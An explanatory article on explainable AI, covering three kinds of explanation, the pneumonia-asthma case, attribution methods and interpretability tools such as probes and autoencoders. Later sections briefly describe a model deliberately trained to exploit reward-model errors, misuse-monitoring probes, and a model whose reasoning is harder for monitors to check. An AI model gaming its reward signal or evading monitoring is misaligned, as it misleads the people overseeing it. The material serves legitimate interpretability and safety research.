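# Three kinds of explanation for learned systems: which features were used, where the system errs, and what justifies its outputs

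## What are the three kinds of explanation?

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which pneumonia patients will die can gather the records of past patients, note who died, and run an algorithm that searches for a formula to fit the data. Programs made this way can diagnose diseases, recognise speech and translate text, often very well, but often nobody knows how they do it. The research field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to find out.

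People who ask for an explanation may want different things, and none of the three kinds of explanation implies another. A developer may want a feature explanation, which shows which facts about a case the program's answer depended on. A safety inspector may want an error explanation, which shows when the program gets things wrong. A patient may have no interest in the program and only want a justification, which is a good reason to believe its answer.

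### The parts of a learned system

The *learner* is the trained system whose behaviour somebody wants to explain. It takes in a description of a case, made up of properties called *features*, and produces an *output*, which may be a number, a label or a decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, each described by 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. A learner can also compute its own features. For example, an image classifier receives only pixels, but it may compute a quantity that rises when the picture contains fur, and that quantity is also a feature.

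In the usual notation, x = (x₁, …, xₚ) denotes the features of a case, f is the learner, f(x) is its output, and y is the correct answer, or *ground truth*.

Of these, y causes the most trouble, because what counts as correct depends on what the output is for. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) compares two users of a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. An insurer setting prices wants to know who will die given the usual treatment. A hospital deciding whom to admit wants to know who would be in danger without that treatment. The same f(x) can be right for the insurer and wrong for the hospital. Training data usually record only one candidate for y, often the cheapest to collect, which may not be the one the user cares about.

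Every output depends on a *learning pipeline*: the training data, the inputs, the learner's internal representations, and the rule that turns its final number into a decision. An explanation can stop at the learned function f or go further back. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) uses this depth as one of its three dimensions for classifying explanations. Suppose a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that mattered is the shallower explanation. An account of how the training data led the system to rely on those pixels is deeper, and Sheh and Monteath point out that it may also suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

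There is also a difference between explaining one output and explaining a whole model. Caruana and colleagues used a type of model that makes this easy to see, a generalized additive model, in which each feature contributes its own term and the terms simply add up:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

This version of the model also has some terms for pairs of features. The score is in log odds, so a total of zero means an even chance of the event. Graphs of all the terms explain the whole model. For pneumonia, the age term is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about +0.35 for those 85 and over. To explain a single output, one reads each graph at that patient's value and sorts the results by size.

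The two exercises can look very different. On a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues had a model with more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through, so they examined individual patients instead. One had a predicted probability of return of 0.93, against an average of about 0.09. The largest terms were for the number of past hospital stays, which was 40 in all and 19 in the previous year. Another patient had almost the same probability but shared none of these leading terms. The six largest were all for drugs, most of them used to treat cancer or its side effects.

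### What makes each kind true

The clearest way to tell the three kinds of explanation apart is to ask what would make a given statement true.

A *feature explanation* states which features the learner's output depends on, and how. It describes only f. For example, "The score drops when asthma changes from no to yes and everything else stays the same" is true if f behaves that way, whatever happens to real patients. You can check it without knowing the right answer for any case.

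*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) defines explanation in roughly this way, as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does, which must predict the model's output. Its example is a classifier that seems to tell cows from camels but actually responds only to the background, which makes it a good detector of meadows and deserts. This claim can be tested by showing the classifier animals against both backgrounds. The paper's example of a bad explanation is that a model predicts survival perfectly because a famous pathologist developed it. That may or may not be a reason to trust the model f, but it contains no information about what f does.

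According to the textbook chapter *Explainability*, feature explanations show how a model used its inputs to reach a decision, but not why the model is right, if it is right.

An *error explanation* states the conditions under which the learner's outputs are wrong. It concerns f(x) compared with y. In its simplest form it names a condition C, some describable group of cases, such that errors are more common inside the group than outside it:

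P(f(x) ≠ y | C) > P(f(x) ≠ y | not C)

For the animal classifier, the condition is "cows in deserts and camels in meadows". Someone who knows from the feature explanation that the classifier goes by background can guess this condition only if they also know that its task is to name the animal. If the task were to sort landscape photographs, the same f would have the same feature explanation but make no such errors.

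A *justification* is a reason to accept an output that rests on *outside features*, meaning properties of the case that the learner neither received nor computed. It concerns the link between an outside feature z and y. For example, if the classifier labels a picture "camel" and the photographer's notebook records that the picture shows a camel seen at close range, the notebook is an excellent reason to accept the output, provided that the entry is really there and that entries of that sort are generally correct, meaning that P(y = "camel" | z) is high. The function f does not appear in that expression, so the notebook would support the label just as well if someone had produced it by tossing a coin.

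Other writers use the word "justification" differently. Sheh and Monteath use it for any explanation of a specific decision or group of decisions, as opposed to an explanation of how the system behaves in general. *Explainability* uses it for a narrative, written after the decision, that shows the decision to be consistent with a set of rules, as a judge's opinion does. The chapter adds that different justifications may support opposite decisions on the same inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves the word for the grounds for using a model at all, across everyone it will affect, and divides these into grounds of reliability and moral grounds such as fairness. Justification in this last sense concerns policy, so a hospital could justify using a model and still have no answer for a particular patient who asks whether it is safe to go home.

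Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, come closer. They wanted to explain the evidence for a prediction, rather than the model, to people with no training in machine learning. Their program picks out the features that mattered most to a prediction, sorts them into evidence for it, evidence against it and expected evidence that is missing, and adds sentences from Wikipedia on what the features mean. However, nearly all the evidence comes from features the model used, so by the definition above the resulting texts are mostly feature explanations in plain English.

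The three kinds of explanation developed separately. Biran and McKeown recount that in the rule-based expert systems of the late twentieth century, showing the chain of rules behind a conclusion was often enough, because a user who could follow the rules could also judge whether the conclusion was sound. This no longer worked for learned models, and researchers took up different parts of the problem. Statisticians and computer scientists developed ways to measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The best known is probably the method in Ribeiro and colleagues' *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In 2014, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh published a paper on describing a system's failures in words. Meanwhile, designers of recommender systems were studying which reasons for a recommendation satisfied users most.

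### Asthma and pneumonia

A real case shows how easily the kinds run together. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.)

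The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but people could see what it had learned, including a rule that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Asthmatics probably also noticed trouble breathing sooner and came in earlier. Caruana describes this explanation as the doctors' considered judgement. An experiment to confirm it is hard to imagine, because it would mean withholding care from some asthmatics.

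The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. Their argument used no direct evidence about the networks. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too. They could have repaired that fault, but they worried more about faults they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it.

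Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the original datasets. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared it with, and it showed the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the first project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same cause, early and aggressive treatment, and recommended further investigation.

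The statements in this story include all three kinds of explanation. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a true feature explanation. "The predictions are too low for asthmatics, if a hospital uses them to decide on admission" is an error explanation, and it depends on taking y to be the danger a patient would face without hospital care. The doctors' remark about intensive care is harder to classify. Intensive care was not among the 46 features, so it is an outside feature. The fact that asthmatics get intensive care justifies the insurer in accepting the forecast that an asthmatic will probably survive, but it gives the hospital a reason to reject that forecast, because the hospital might send a patient with a low score home without intensive care.

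### An invented triage model

The pneumonia data are too rich for working things out by hand, so it helps to have a toy version. Imagine a hospital that uses a small model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The model computes

score = 0.10 + 0.20 (if the patient is over 65) − 0.08 (if the patient has asthma)

and the hospital admits everyone who scores 0.15 or more. The model learned these numbers from deaths recorded after treatment, which is why the asthma term is negative. Ground truth for the hospital's purpose is something else, namely whether the patient truly needs hospital care.

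A thousand patients arrive. Half are over 65, and a fifth of each half have asthma.

| Group | Patients | Truly need hospital care | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or under, no asthma | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | send home |
| 65 or under, asthma | 100 | 30 | 0.02 | send home |
| Over 65, no asthma | 400 | 320 | 0.30 | admit |
| Over 65, asthma | 100 | 90 | 0.22 | admit |

In both age groups, asthmatics need hospital care more often than other patients do, while the model gives them lower scores.

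The model never receives the patient's blood oxygen, so blood oxygen is an outside feature for this learner. A nurse can measure it in a few seconds with a finger clip, and it is clearly relevant to whether someone with pneumonia is safe at home. It would not be an outside feature for a learner given the real pneumonia records, whose 46 features included a measurement of oxygen in the blood.

The model gives a 40-year-old woman with asthma a score of 0.02, and the hospital sends her home. The nurse's clip shows a normal reading. Here is one explanation of each kind.

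- **Feature explanation:** Her score is low because she is not over 65 and because she has asthma.
- **Error explanation:** The model sends home every asthmatic of 65 or under, and in no other group is its decision wrong so often.
- **Justification:** Her blood oxygen is normal, and patients of her age with normal blood oxygen can usually recover safely at home.

All three explanations can be true of her at once. The feature explanation accounts for her score but not for the decision, which depends on which side of 0.15 the score falls. A feature can move the score a good deal without moving it across that line. The error explanation is about a group. It gives her doctor a reason to look again, but it does not show whether she is among the 30 who need a bed or the 70 who do not.

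The justification applies to her own case and doesn't depend on the model. If the clip had shown a low reading, her score and the reasons for it would have been the same, but the hospital would not have had this justification for sending her home. A doctor who saw only the feature explanation might well be alarmed that asthma had counted in favour of discharge, while the nurse with the clip would be reassured without ever having seen the formula.

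## How can we find out which features a learner used?

A learner used a feature if changing that feature would have changed the learner's output. With a program, you can often check this directly by changing an input, running the program again and comparing the results. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that this makes causes easier to establish inside a computer system than in nature.

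A test of which features a learner used has to allow several features to change together. Suppose an alarm goes off when it detects smoke or heat, and a fire produces both. If only one of them is removed, the alarm still rings because of the other. Changing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that the alarm used neither.

### Weights, ablation and local models

If a model is small enough, you can see which features it used by reading its formula. The triage model adds 0.20 for patients over 65 and subtracts 0.08 for asthma, and those two numbers fully describe how it treats those features. However, the size of a weight depends on the units. A model that takes age in years gives every patient the same score as one that takes age in decades if its weight for age is one tenth as large. Reading also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues had a model with more than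 4,000 terms, each readable but together too many to read, and a large neural network has billions of weights that mean little on their own.

*Ablation* means removing or replacing a feature to see whether the output changes. It works even if you cannot see the formula. The 40-year-old woman with asthma has a score of 0.02. If the hospital enters her as having no asthma, the score rises to 0.10. If it enters her as over 65 and leaves the asthma in, the score rises to 0.22.

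Most learners cannot run with a feature left blank, so something must take its place, and choosing the replacement is the hard part. For a program that sorts documents by the words in them, zero is a natural choice because it means the word is absent. Zero doesn't work for blood pressure, because no living patient has that reading. Many methods use the average value instead. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think the choice should depend on who wants the explanation. A bank manager who wants to know why the system refused a loan may be satisfied with a comparison to the average applicant, but the person who applied would learn more from a comparison with similar people who got their loans.

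LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, summarises many ablations in one simple formula. (The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations".) To explain an output f(x), the program makes many altered copies z of the case, runs the learner on all of them, and gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a linear one with few terms, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

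Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation consists of the weights in g.

For a picture, LIME makes the copies by greying out patches. If a classifier distinguishes cows from camels by the background, the large weights should fall on the grass or the sand. On the triage model, LIME would return roughly 0.20 and −0.08, because that model is already linear. When the learner is nonlinear, the straight-line approximation holds only near the case, and the explanation depends on how quickly π(z) falls with distance, so two reasonable settings can give different explanations of the same output.

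### Shapley values and gradients

Changing features one at a time gives ambiguous results when they interact. Fernández-Loría and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has three yes-or-no features and the following formula:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁A₃ + 10·A₂A₃

The score is 22 when all three features are present. Adding A₃ last raises the score by 20 points, but adding it first doesn't change the score, because A₃ works only in combination with the others. It is therefore unclear how much of the 22 to credit to A₃.

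In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley solved the equivalent problem of how players should divide what they have earned together. His solution averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Of the six orders here, A₃ adds 20 in two, 10 in two and 0 in two, so its share is 10. A₁ and A₂ get 6 each, and the three shares add up to 22.

The general formula for the *Shapley value* of feature i is

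φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and p is the total number of features. The quantity v(S) is the learner's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have stand-in values, such as values drawn from other patients. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

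The shares always add up to the difference between this case's output and the output with nothing known. The drawback is the amount of computing, since the 46 features in the pneumonia records have about 70 trillion subsets. SHAP, the program that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, therefore estimates the shares from a sample.

The triage model is small enough for an exact calculation. Half of the thousand patients are over 65 and a fifth have asthma, so the average score is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.016 = 0.184. The next table shows how the average changes as we add facts about the woman.

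| Known about her | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.184 |
| Age only | 0.084 |
| Asthma only | 0.120 |
| Age and asthma | 0.020 |

Take age first. It lowers the average by 0.100, and asthma then lowers it by another 0.064. In the other order, asthma comes first and lowers it by 0.064, and age takes off the remaining 0.100. The numbers agree because the model contains no interactions, so the Shapley values are −0.100 for age and −0.064 for asthma:

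0.184 − 0.100 − 0.064 = 0.020

These *attributions*, the numbers that give each feature's share of the output, depend on the comparison group. If the hospital compares her only with patients aged 65 or under, whose average is 0.084, age gets a share of zero and asthma accounts for the entire difference.

For neural networks there is a cheaper approach, which is to measure the slope of the output with respect to each input, ∂f/∂xᵢ. Training algorithms already compute slopes of this kind, and one backward pass through the network gives them for every pixel in an image. But a slope describes only what would happen after a tiny change. Suppose a risk score rises with age up to 80 and then levels off. For a patient of 90 the slope is zero, although age has raised the score a great deal. The method of *integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a reference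 case x′ to the actual case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For the triage model, with the average patient as the reference, integrated gradients again gives −0.100 and −0.064, because the slopes are the same everywhere and so the path makes no difference. For a learner whose features interact, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree.

### Why asthma moved the score but not the decision

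The woman may care less about her score than about why the hospital sent her home. A *counterfactual explanation* answers that by finding a change that would have flipped the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of features E that meets two conditions. Changing all the features in E to chosen alternative values changes the decision, and changing only some of them does not. If C is the decision rule, c is the decision and I′(E) is the case with the features in E changed, then

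C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ within E

The second condition excludes features that make no difference. One decision can still have several explanations. For one loan applicant in their data, the researchers list three: the loan was larger than average, the income was lower than average, and two credit-score figures were below average. Changing any one of the three would have been enough for the applicant to get the loan.

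The hospital admits patients who score 0.15 or more. Without asthma the woman would score 0.10, and the hospital would still send her home. If she were over 65 she would score 0.22, and the hospital would admit her. Changing both features would also get her admitted, but changing her age is enough, so the pair fails the second condition and her age is the only counterfactual explanation.

Shapley values assign asthma about two fifths of the gap between her score (0.02) and the average (0.184), while the counterfactual explanation leaves asthma out. Both are correct, because Shapley values divide that gap among the features, while the counterfactual explanation concerns which side of the 0.15 threshold her score falls on. Asthma never changes any patient's decision in this model, because it lowers scores from 0.10 to 0.02 for younger patients and from 0.30 to 0.22 for older ones, and neither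 change crosses the threshold.

You could calculate Shapley values for the decision instead, counting 1 for "admit" and 0 for "send home". The average is then 0.5, age gets −0.5 and asthma gets 0. This is better, but the values still don't show whether removing one feature would change the decision. If the system in the three-feature example outputs yes when the score is 1 or more, A₁ and A₂ get 0.5 each and A₃ gets 0, although A₃ had the largest share of the score. A system that outputs yes only when A₁ and A₂ are both present would give the same values. But changing the answer requires removing both features in the first system, while removing either one is enough in the second. A rejected loan applicant would probably want to know whether one change would be enough.

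Counterfactual explanations can change with the decision cut-off. If the hospital lowered its cut-off to 0.08, it would still send the woman home, but changing either her age or her asthma status alone would now get her admitted. Her Shapley values for the score would stay the same, because the score doesn't depend on the cut-off.

The explanation also depends on the replacement values. Suppose someone replaced her features with population averages, making her "half over 65" and "a fifth asthmatic". Replacing age alone would give 0.12 and replacing asthma alone would give 0.084, both too low for admission. Replacing both would give 0.184, so the explanation would have to include both features. Averages are obviously a bad choice here, because nobody is half over 65, but the right replacement for a feature like income is less clear.

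A correct counterfactual explanation can also be useless as advice. The woman, for example, can't decide to be over 65. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack, and he gains little from learning that it would not have warned him if he were a woman. Their search program therefore lets users set a penalty for changing each feature, so that it looks first for changes a person could make.

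### Features that a network builds for itself

All these methods work best, and are still a natural choice, when the inputs are a short list of named items, such as the entries in a patient's record. A large language model instead receives *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a number for every token in a long prompt doesn't explain much. For example, if the model solves an arithmetic problem, its answer may depend on an intermediate result that appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers who study these models therefore look for features inside the network, although many of their tools still work by replacing something or measuring a slope.

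At each token, the network holds a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Each layer in turn reads this list and adds to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a feature as a direction in the space of these activations. For example, one feature might be a combination of numbers that rises whenever the text is in French.

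The simplest way to look for such a feature is a *probe*. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier to use those activations to tell the two kinds of text apart. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published designs that month for probes that could monitor their models for misuse.

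However, a probe shows only that information is present, and Naseem warns that the model may not use it. If the hospital had a network that read each patient's full notes, a probe might detect from the activations whether a patient smoked, even if erasing that information would leave every score unchanged. Researchers can test whether a network uses information with *activation patching*. They run the network on an altered input, restore one internal activation from the run on the original input, and see whether the original output comes back. Naseem calls this the gold standard for finding causes inside a network, but it takes a lot of computation. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses gradients.

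A probe can also find only what the researcher thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* avoid this by learning their own list of features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Training reduces the error in this approximation and, in the standard version, penalises the total size of the weights aⱼ. As a result, nearly all the weights are zero for any given activation. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common. The dictionary may have millions of entries, too many for people to name, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system in which other language models write the labels.

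People turned to these dictionaries because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features overlap. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a misreading, caused mostly by poor tools and flaws in the design of early networks. Cammarata reports that with later design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of language models, Tigges, Kowal and others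 (2026), Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire, found that the models' neurons are also sparsely active and easy to describe briefly.

If this is right, researchers can study the network itself instead of an approximation to it. The reception was mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate could be correct even if every neuron had an accurate label, because you can't learn from a label how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. In June 2026, researchers at Anthropic were also still developing new versions of sparse autoencoders (Der, Kamath and Thompson 2026, in *Circuits Updates*).

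*Attribution graphs* are meant to show how features combine. The nodes are sparse autoencoder features active on one prompt, and the arrows are gradient-based estimates of how much each feature affected other features and the output.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph to investigate an odd result. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's answer. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool had run, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the model's earlier calculation had more influence. The output alone could not have shown whether the model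 had calculated the answer in advance or gone back to the problem after seeing the tool's result.

### Turning activations into text

Attribution graphs and lists of dictionary entries take time to read. Two methods Anthropic published in 2026 give their results in words.

The *Jacobian lens*, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses slopes. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation would affect the network's final layer, at the same token or a later one, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

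J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies an activation by a matrix of slopes averaged over many prompts, then applies the step the model normally uses to choose its next token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model write, now or later. The slopes are averaged because those from a single prompt would also reflect how that prompt used a concept. When a model counted to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

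The lens mainly covers concepts with one-token names, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, adds that the lens shows which variables a model has stored but not how the model computed them. The reviewer expected it to miss some concepts and report others wrongly, but was impressed by the experiments in which replacing an intermediate concept changed the model's answer. France is such a concept when the question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, because it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) published an improved version that fits separate matrices to different groups of activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

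Even a successful replacement may not affect every way a model uses a piece of information. In an example from Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a model seemed to use the same fact about Spanish by two routes. The intervention disrupted explicit reports and flexible reasoning but not automatic language processing. A researcher who tested only the automatic processing would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the replaced feature.

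*Natural language autoencoders*, the subject of the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, write whole paragraphs. One copy of a language model receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really contains, so nobody can mark the descriptions right or wrong. Accurate reconstruction is a substitute. In the finished systems it accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

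This error measure does not require the description to make sense to people, and early attempts sometimes produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on notes from another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. This initial training, together with a penalty for drift in the writing during later training, kept the descriptions readable.

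One experiment shows how editing a description of a model's activation can help establish which features the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot, and normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They turned the old and new versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses made no sense.

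Descriptions can also help trace an output to the training data, which is the deeper sort of explanation that Sheh and Monteath recommend. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the message mentioned vodka. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

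Earlier tools needed more direction. *LatentQA*, for instance, trains a model to answer questions about activations, so a researcher has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask about Russian. They also think a question may lead the model to guess.

A harder test used a model that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. One of the trained model's habits was adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents with natural language autoencoders could work out the underlying cause of its habits without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help reliably. They revealed features for separate habits, including adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

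The descriptions often get details wrong, for example by quoting sentences that are not in the text, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens. The method also takes far more compute than probes or sparse autoencoders. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe the activation at every token in a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens.

Two leading teams have put aside the field's long-held ambition to take a network apart completely and explain how every piece works. Nanda (2025) described Google DeepMind's change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and cited a case in which pushing a model's activations in one direction had worked better than more complex methods. Lindsey (2026) later wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would concentrate on work likely to help with safety immediately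 or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for people to check in the text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate its models' activations into words, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

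## How can we tell whether a feature explanation is true?

Suppose a doctor reads two explanations of the triage model's low score for the 40-year-old woman with asthma. The first is that the model treated her asthma as a danger, but her age mattered more. The second is that her age and her asthma both lowered her score. The first probably sounds better to a doctor, but the second is true, because the formula subtracts 0.08 for asthma.

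*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes the way the learner reached its output. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, make much the same distinction between "persuasibility" and "fidelity". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of what the prediction depended on. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, likewise warn that convincing but false explanations give people unsupported confidence in AI.

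You can't test faithfulness by checking whether explanations help people do their jobs. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights parts of a text, supposedly the ones the learner relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when the learner is right and random punctuation marks when the learner is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false.

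Asking experts to grade the explanations doesn't work either. Experts can identify the words that ought to matter, but a learner that makes a mistake may have relied on other words, and they would then give a true explanation of the mistake a low grade. A test of faithfulness must compare the explanation with the learner itself. For the triage model, we can do this by reading the formula. Nobody knows the correct explanations for a large network, so researchers use indirect tests, all of which can mislead.

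### Removing the important features

The most obvious test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blank input and putting the top features back. Two common measures express the same ideas for the k highest-ranked features:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k)

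If the ranking is good, the first number should be large and the second close to zero.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this test can miss a feature that has a backup, as with the alarm that responds to smoke or heat.

A second problem with deletion tests is that removing parts of an input makes it unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, with an average colour. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, those networks reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information was therefore still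 in the pictures, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. A deletion test can't separate this effect from the loss of important features.

### Training again without them

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. The researchers tried 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each altered version of a collection.

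Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network) all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than a filter that finds edges without using the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the results from 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better than random.

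However, the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the hospital's records also show who draws a pension, and that everyone over 65 does and nobody younger does. The triage model ignores this entry and relies on age more than on anything else. If we delete age and retrain, the new model will give the pension entry a weight of 0.20 and make exactly the same decisions as before, which are right for 840 of the thousand patients. Accuracy has not fallen, so ROAR would count age as unimportant. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism in general terms. Hooker and colleagues knew about the problem and recommended deleting more and more features, so that accuracy drops sharply once the last duplicate is gone.

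ROAR can also give a high score to a ranking that has nothing to do with the learner. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) compared two ways of deleting half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks still reached 71 per cent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle. Neither method used any information about a network, so the difference came entirely from how the missing pixels were arranged.

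They then blurred the maps that attribution methods produce. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, for the same reason that photocopying a letter can't add news from its author. In symbols, if Z stands for the network and the method, A for the map, Ã for the blurred map and X for the picture, then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another once the picture is known. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did slightly better still, 78 of 81, on ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce such problems. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Some of the winners' advantage may therefore have come from the shape of what they removed.

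A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the network may recognize the bird from the shape of the gap.

These faults all arise because ROAR measures how well a new network can predict y from the remaining data, whereas a feature explanation concerns f. A method can therefore do well on ROAR by finding the pixels that would be most useful to networks in general, whether or not f used them.

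### Scrambling the learner

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are pictures in which brightness shows how much each pixel mattered. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and redrew the map at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network to memorise them. Such a network can score over 95 per cent on its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones, because it has learned nothing general about the pictures.

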